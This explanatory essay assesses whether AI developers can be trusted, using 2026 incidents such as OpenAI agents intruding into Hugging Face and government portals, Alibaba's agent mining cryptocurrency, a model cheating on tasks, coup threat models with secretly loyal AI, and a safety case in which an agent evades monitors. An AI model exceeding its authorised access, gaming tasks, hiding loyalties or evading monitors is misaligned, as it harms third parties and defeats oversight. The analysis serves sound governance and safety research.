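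The intrusion happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* relays OpenAI's account that its security team spotted the unusual activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its side, and the two teams then got in touch. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

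At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had also reached four other services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). In late August, OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports, but some things remained undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

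An earlier intrusion took longer to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported. The timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) goes like this:

1. In mid-August, OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old agent activity because of the Hugging Face incident.
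2. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
3. The agency read the email the next day and informed Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September.
4. On 22 September, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the intrusion public about two weeks after the email. He said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, but accepted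 that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on officials' emails and texts to describe delays on the Australian side as well.

American cases followed within days. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to break into an Education Department website. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), Altman described the company's review of its agents' internet use as "extensive and ongoing."

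Outsiders can also contribute to a developer's safety record. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, searched public web archives and found more cases of agents probing government sites, including a failed attempt to break into Canada's national library and archives. They found no case in which an agent had obtained non-public information. However, researchers cannot always tell from an archived trace whose agent left it.

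At the start of July, OpenAI's record showed no sign of any of this, although the Australian intrusion had already happened. The index published that month ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but its evidence included a warning. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It then waited nearly four weeks after finding the Australian intrusion to tell the agency.

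The index also describes an earlier case in Canada, in which twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company only banned the account. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. Altman then apologised and promised to improve how the company notifies police.

Laws that require developers to report incidents might not fill the gap. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but every kind of incident on its list involves death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion into a statistics portal might not qualify.

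### Incidents at other developers

Other companies besides OpenAI have incidents on their records, and the closest parallel is at Alibaba. During routine training, an experimental agent called ROME began to explore internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall, rather than the research team, raised the alarm. Alibaba described the episode in a research paper, and the index's graders credited the company with handling the problem properly.

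The Future of Life Institute lists other kinds of harm at other companies:

- **Anthropic** reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. It banned the accounts, told those affected and published a report, which some critics found short on technical detail.
- **Google** faces a lawsuit alleging that its Gemini chatbot drove a man to suicide.
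- **Meta** lost a case in New Mexico in which the jury found that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The penalty was $375 million.
- **xAI**'s Grok produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, by researchers' estimates, of which some 23,000 depicted children. The company at first blamed users.
- **DeepSeek** left more than a million records exposed online, including users' conversations. It secured them within about half an hour of a warning but never replied to the researchers who had sent it.

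Anthropic ranked first, but it also faces the gravest allegation. News reports have linked Claude to the targeting of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where an American strike killed more than a hundred people. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction between the reported link and the company's ranking. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved.

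These cases are too different in kind to add up and compare by total. In some, people used a system to hurt others. In others, a product allegedly harmed its own users, and DeepSeek's was an ordinary computer security failure. Only the incidents at OpenAI and Alibaba involved agents doing things nobody had asked for, which is the kind of failure that matters most for superintelligence.

Even there, comparing companies requires knowing how many agents each one ran, for how long and with how much access to the internet. A company with no such incidents on record may control its agents better, run fewer of them or search less thoroughly for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion because it went back through old activity, and its record would look better today if it had not done so.

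### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that a developer has had no failures at all. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials, and the calculation is short:

1. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
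3. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.
4. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

To show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. To match the 0.04% figure for nuclear reactors, the developer would need about 7,500 trials without a failure. To show that the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, the careful builder's figure in the earlier example, the developer would need 29, and nobody will get to build superintelligence that many times.

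The same arithmetic limits what a company can infer from its products. If a developer has released 20 models without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 14%. Even billions of conversations with those models would not count as independent trials, because a hidden flaw in a model would be present in every conversation with it. The risk in an ordinary conversation is also different from the risk of releasing a more powerful system.

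The formula holds only if someone notices every failure. If a developer detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*, and showing a risk below 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 trials instead of 3,000. This correction matters in practice, since OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Australian intrusion.

These limits will matter for everyday failures only when models are good enough to produce long clean records, and current models are nowhere near that point. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the company's test results for new models, often reports failure rates of 1% or more. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs when given ordinary tasks as an agent. Single attempts to get past its safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the lower rate, a tester needs only about 200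 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Three thousand trials without a safety failure are evidence about the next trial only if it is similar to them. Superintelligence would by definition be able to do things that its predecessors could not. A weak model may have behaved safely because it was unable to cause serious harm, and that protection disappears as models improve.

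Older industries learned from their accidents, and Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI developers may be unable to. Some harms could be global or irreversible, leaving nobody able to apply the lesson. Capabilities can improve suddenly, before safeguards are ready. And if a capable model can behave well only when tested, good test results are weaker evidence of safety for more capable models.

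Some parts of a record should carry over to new models better than others. How quickly a company tells victims about an incident, whether it keeps promises that have come to work against its interests, and whether its managers listen to employees who raise concerns all depend on people and procedures, so a new model does not make this evidence obsolete. But this behavior can change under pressure, as the retreat from pause pledges shows, and the pressure will probably be greatest when a company is close to superintelligence.

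### Can a poor record disqualify?

Despite these limits, a safety record can help rule developers out. If a developer's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of any failure in its first 50 trials would be just under 5%. One failure in those trials would therefore cast serious doubt on a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, though supporting that claim takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

Bad results are also better evidence about how a company would handle stronger systems than good results are. If a company cannot keep track of today's agents, people have reason to doubt that it could keep track of more capable ones. The inference is not certain, because companies can learn. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by searching for other incidents and letting independent firms publish their findings, and the industry began to plan a standards body.

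A rule that excluded every company with an incident would give companies less reason to look for incidents or admit to them. It would make more sense to exclude companies that conceal incidents, report them late or repeat them. Under such a rule, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia would count against it more than the intrusion itself. The rule would work only if others could discover incidents a company had not reported, which is one reason to give outside auditors access to internal records.

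Using the index to decide who qualifies would also require a pass mark. If the minimum were a C for existential safety, all nine companies in the index would fail. A minimum of D+ would admit Anthropic and OpenAI, and a minimum of D would add Google DeepMind. The choice of minimum depends on how much risk is acceptable, which a letter grade does not measure.

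## Which company structures can hold a builder to its promises?

Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped major promises in 2026. A company's legal structure could make such retreats harder by letting somebody other than its managers stop them. Five questions help to show whether it does:

1. Who can stop a training run or a release?
2. Who appoints those people?
3. Who can remove them?
4. What are they told?
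5. Who can enforce their decision in court?

One weakness in a company's structure can undermine its other safeguards. A committee with the power to halt a release is of little use if the chief executive can replace its members, or if nobody shows it worrying test results. The power to halt training matters too, because a superintelligence could do harm before release. For example, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

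### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls this company despite owning 26% of it. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and they set conditions before agreeing not to object.

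Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum does not mention halting a training run, but the committee may be able to do that too, since it oversees how the company develops models and OpenAI promised it an "effective approval right" over related actions. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses each model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

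Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. However, the memorandum gives outsiders no say in who sits on the Foundation's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the two boards were almost identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, to stay off the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

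Kolter can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This helps only if managers tell the directors what matters, because the memorandum does not give him a general right to inspect the company.

OpenAI's structure is unusually strong on enforcement. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum, which OpenAI cannot terminate alone. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its power to appoint directors. It also pays for any experts the state hires to review such a plan. But the memorandum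 does not allow the state to halt a model. If the committee let a dangerous release go ahead, an attorney general would probably have to persuade a judge that the directors had breached their duties.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the committee's powers but considered the restructuring a major loss for the public. It wrote that these arrangements faced their most significant test nine months later, around the time of the Hugging Face incident.

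In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay shows that the company can stop itself, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have forced a reluctant chief executive to stop, because Beaumont traces it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and mentions no order from the committee.

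The committee did gain a member who might try. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board that month. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. By November his estimate for the next year had risen to about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that the labs should stop working on better algorithms "right now". He would need his colleagues' support to order OpenAI to do so.

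### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a looser duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares in November, says they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must leave stockholders' financial interests out of safety decisions.

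Anthropic's main innovation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though the company's founders helped select the first ones. At the time of the filing, four seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

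The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy, so they can almost never outvote the founders. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it.

The trust cannot itself order Anthropic to stop a training run. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) cites a passage in the IPO filing that denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a run, a trustee would have to convince the directors or help replace them. The board's role is also unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that the board decides whether to release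 a dangerous model.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as more powerful and says it can block major decisions under undisclosed rules. The two accounts may be compatible. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops, notes that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which presumably gives the trust time to act through its directors. But the trust agreement was not public when loops wrote the post, and a separate, unpublished voting agreement might limit whom the trust can appoint.

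A vacancy on the board weakened the trust further. One of the four directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trust had not named a replacement. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore lacked a majority for about five months, although it could have restored it by filling the seat.

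Anthropic employees other than the founders receive a class of share that votes only on certain matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This may be a sensible protection against bad trustees, but it also means that the people the trust is supposed to restrain can remove that restraint if enough of them agree.

Shareholders can enforce some of these obligations in court. Delaware law lets investors in a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' balancing duty if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic has said that the company, and groups of large stockholders who have held their shares long enough, can enforce the trust agreement. The people a catastrophe would harm cannot sue on either ground unless they are such investors, and no attorney general represents them as one would represent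 a charity's beneficiaries.

### Developers under a founder or a parent company

At Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, the answers to most of the five questions depend on the controlling owners. Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, which let him outvote everyone else. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together long held a narrow majority of the votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google refused in 2021.

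These companies have boards and safety teams, and some have written rules for severe risks. But whoever controls the votes can replace a director who insists on following those rules. Minority shareholders can sue, but a court would normally ask whether the directors had wronged the company or its investors, not whether they had endangered the public.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind |
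|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a run or release? | Chief executive; Foundation's safety committee can halt releases | Managers and board; the trust acts through directors | Managers and, in the end, controlling owners |
| Who appoints them? | Foundation's board | Trust elects four directors, founders' votes decide three | Controlling owners |
| Who can remove them? | Foundation's board | Trust, for its four; founders and staff can overrule the trust | Controlling owners |
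| What are they told? | Committee's chair gets what company directors get | Trust gets notice of some actions; its full rights are unclear | Owners can demand what they like; no independent overseer |
| Who can enforce it in court? | Attorneys general of two states | Some shareholders | Shareholders, mostly over their own losses |

Founder control can help safety, because investors cannot dismiss a controlling founder for delaying a profitable model. Anthropic relies on this argument when it calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But the same control would protect a reckless founder just as well. Founder control therefore adds nothing to the case that a builder is responsible, because the company's conduct still depends on the character of the people in charge.

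### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The main test of a structure meant to overrule its chief executive came in November 2023, before the latest reforms. At the time, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole enterprise, and investors could not vote on its members. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Altman was back as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

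On paper, the board did well on most of the five questions. It could remove the chief executive, it chose its own members, and no shareholder could dismiss it. No court overturned its decision. By its own account, it failed on the fourth question because it could not trust what Altman told it. It lost because the company could not function without its staff, and the staff would not work for the board. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

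People who had hoped that a nonprofit board could restrain a frontier company took this as proof that it could not. In their view, a board's legal control lasts only until the people who supply the money, computing power and talent object.

Altman's defenders blame the directors instead. The board gave the staff and the public almost no explanation, and had not won over the people whose support it needed. A better board might have used the same powers successfully. Some would add that the revolt was a useful check, because a few directors who answered to nobody had tried to decide the company's future over a weekend.

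Accounts also differ on whether safety was a reason for Altman's dismissal. An independent review commissioned by OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Both accounts can be true, because a board that cannot rely on what it is told about safety procedures has a problem with both trust and safety, even if no particular model alarmed it.

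The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a visibly dangerous model and explained why. Employees might well support such a board, and in September 2026 OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led to a delay. The episode is stronger evidence that the five questions are incomplete, because they cover legal rights, which work only if enough people inside the company go along with them.

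Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) traces OpenAI's restructuring to the dismissal and its reversal. The attorneys general set out the safety committee's powers in the agreement that followed, but gave the committee no new leverage over staff or investors.

### If the builder seizes power

Even a builder that keeps control of its system could be dangerous, because it could use the system to take power for itself. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, might do this.

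Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, and civil servants have to carry out policy. When enough of them refuse, a coup fails. AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could do this work in their place, and their refusal would no longer matter. The report identifies three ways in which this could help somebody to seize power:

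- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An institution could replace staff with AI systems that obey its head, including orders that human staff would have refused.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build a hidden allegiance into a system that appears to serve everybody. If the armed forces or other institutions then relied on it, the plotter could make use of that allegiance later.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people inside an AI project or a government could have the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

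Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* says the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. State ownership of a project would therefore not remove the danger.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated the board by threatening to stop work. They could use the same threat against a chief executive who wanted to do something terrible, but it would be much weaker if AI systems did most of the company's work and obeyed its managers. Human staff could still speak out if they knew what was going on.

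The responsible-builder-first argument depends on the careful developer having a lead, but a longer lead brings that developer closer to the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. So a builder could be excellent at controlling its AI and still be the wrong one to put first.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a secret loyalty in one provider's AI could not compromise all of those systems at once.

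Sharing access to a system conflicts with other safety measures. A system that can design weapons is dangerous if a few people who want power control it, but sharing it widely would also give it to some people who want to kill. Giving access to a limited number of institutions that watch each other might be a compromise. Audits have a different weakness, because a plotter would try to hide a secret loyalty from the auditors.

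Existing structures barely address this danger. The California memorandum lets OpenAI's safety committee halt releases, but a coup would not require a release, and no clause covers what managers may do with a model privately. Altman has promised to spread power widely, and *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) backed an international organisation that could help slow frontier development. These aims are welcome, but a chief executive's promise is a poor safeguard against his own misuse of power.

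A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup by humans would make a takeover by AI more likely. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

### Can a structure bind a company that nobody outside can compel?

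A company's internal checks ultimately depend on people chosen by other insiders. Anthropic's trustees elect their successors. OpenAI's Foundation can give up its controlling shares if its own board agrees and it gives California the required notice. The same five questions apply to the board audit committees that AI companies accepted in their White House accord. If all the insiders want to abandon a promise, only an outsider with legal power can hold the company to it.

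Even that outsider may act too slowly. Christiano thinks that within six months of being fully automated, AI research could produce more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. A lawsuit could easily take longer than six months.

A mission may also fail to restrain people who sincerely believe in it. If directors must consider only whether humanity benefits, and they believe it benefits most if their company builds superintelligence before a careless rival, then their duty is to go faster. In its filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Directors who accepted this could approve the plan for the sake of both the mission and the shareholders, and the trust would have no obvious reason to object.

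Imperfect structures can still help, and they matter most when insiders disagree, which is common. A manager who wants to delay a model has a better chance of winning if investors cannot dismiss the board, and a director has a good legal defence for an expensive pause if the rules forbid considering stockholders' profits. Structures can also make it harder for a company to break its promises quickly or unnoticed, for example by requiring 21 days' notice before it changes its mission.

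OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence for this view. The company wanted to free its business from the nonprofit, and two state officials used charity law to make it keep the nonprofit in control. They could do this only because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity ten years earlier. Outsiders do not have this means of intervening at Meta or xAI.

A reasonable test would therefore treat structure as a minimum requirement. A developer should not qualify if nobody can overrule its chief executive, because its promises are then only as good as that person's intentions. Passing would prove much less than failing, since OpenAI's board in 2023 would have passed. Christiano, who now sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, wants the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and does not ask anyone to rely on the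 committee.

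## What can outside auditors and evaluators verify?

Christiano wants to judge developers by what outsiders can verify, but that depends on how much outsiders can see. Published scorecards rely mostly on what companies disclose. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's systems and practices using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how such audits could work. Several of the paper's many authors work for groups that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they say bluntly that present audits can establish little.

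### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company says that it tested a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks, found that ability below its danger threshold, and followed its own rules before release. An auditor can check this claim because each part is specific enough to be shown false, unlike a vague claim such as "our model is safe."

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against, and Brundage and colleagues would use the company's own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. A company's own policies are a weak standard by themselves, since a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve safety frameworks, and the best earned only about a third of the available marks, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still fall far short of their criteria.

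Next, the two sides agree on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Gray-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Auditors also need records and interviews. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies. Chiodo says that auditors who get a million documents can do no more than auditors who get none, and that they primarily need access to people.

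The auditor repeats a sample of the company's experiments to see whether the results match, and adds experiments that the company has not seen. The auditor also tries to get past the model's safeguards and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. To find out whether the company followed its release rules, the auditor reads the record of the decision and asks employees what happened.

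An auditor's report gives its conclusions, reasoning and level of confidence. Before publication, the company can correct factual errors and fix problems. The company's board gets the full text, and a regulator might too, but the public may get only a summary. The conclusions can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or gives it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. They suggest reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, its releases and incidents as they happen, and its models' behaviour continuously.

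An auditor has no power to stop a company that fails an audit. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will insist on audits, which would make failing one expensive. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. But a bad report would halt a training run only if a regulator, a court or the company's own leadership acted on it. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, could use one to justify holding back a release.

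### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks; black-box access, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
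| 2 (moderate) | Months; gray-box access, internal records, wider interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

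They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4.

When the paper came out in January 2026, level 1 was the highest anyone had achieved. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer and examined a model only once. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that, with large investments, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Progress since then has been hard to see, and Krywko reported in September 2026 that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit.

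Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A level 2 audit could therefore expose carelessness but might well miss skilled deception. This limits how much audits at these levels can support the responsible-builder-first argument, which relies on people trusting a developer when it would gain most from hiding a problem.

### A worked safety case

At level 2, auditors would verify most or all of a company's safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At level 3, they would verify every part that matters.

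Imagine a developer that wants to use a new agent for 20,000 research tasks inside the company. Its top claim is that the chance of the agent breaking into anyone else's computers is at most 1%. Three sub-claims support this, and the 3/*n* formula for clean trials gives an upper bound on how often each could fail:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to break in | 3,000 realistic tasks without an attempt | 0.1% of tasks |
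| The company's network blocks attempts | 300 staged attempts, all blocked | 1% of attempts |
| A monitor stops any attempt that the network lets through | 60 staged attempts, all stopped | 5% of attempts |

If the three kinds of failure are independent, the chance of all three in one task is 0.1% × 1% × 5%, or one in two million. Over 20,000 tasks this adds up to 1%, so the developer's case barely succeeds.

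Much of the remaining doubt is about whether the network and the monitor fail independently. An agent clever enough to get through the network may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor never stops such an agent, the chance of at least one break-in rises from 1% to about 18%. If the agent also waits until it has found a hole in the network, the same evidence is compatible with 20 break-ins.

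An auditor can repeat all the trials and get the same results, but still has to judge whether the staged attempts resemble what a capable agent would really do, and whether the agent behaved well only because it recognised a test. A good safety case states these assumptions explicitly, so that people can debate them before the agent starts work.

### Checking a model, a company and a plan

Auditors may learn little about a company from a safety case for one of its agents, even a sound one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could approve a well-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. A company might also protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to theft. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once it controls a chain of software tools.

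Auditors therefore have to check a company's practices as well as its models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper about companies' own auditors, distinguishes risks in the model, risks in the surrounding systems (such as access controls and incident response), and risks in governance (such as board oversight and release rules). An audit of practices can find faults that no test of a model would reveal. For instance, an auditor who asked to see OpenAI's procedures could have discovered that the company had no written requirement to report serious incidents to outsiders.

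Checking whether a developer is fit to build superintelligence is harder, because there is no superintelligence to examine. Regulators could instead examine the developer's plan. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests doing this in stages:

1. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run.
2. Later, they would have to submit a safety case covering the capabilities and risks they expect, their security, and their plans for testing.
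3. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

These rules would apply to training runs above a certain amount of computing power, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. The threshold works only if computing power remains a good guide to capability, and Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the scheme. Christiano expects such improvements once AI automates AI research.

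An auditor could confirm that a developer's plan includes secure computers, a written rule for stopping, and someone with the authority to apply it. The auditor could also compare the developer's earlier forecasts with how its models turned out. If its models had repeatedly surprised it, the developer would be a poor choice to build something much more capable. Even a good forecasting record would leave doubt about superintelligence, because the correct forecasts would all have been about weaker systems.

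### Government evaluators and METR

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of a government department, tests frontier models before release and studies how people can oversee them, but it is not a regulator. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to contribute expertise to technical standards, not impose requirements on developers. The paper also notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test shortly before release may be too late to catch them.

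The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports that the new agreements support tests in classified settings and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

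These agreements give CAISI access because the companies consented to it, and any improvements the companies make in response to its tests are voluntary. But Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI both took part in testing that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

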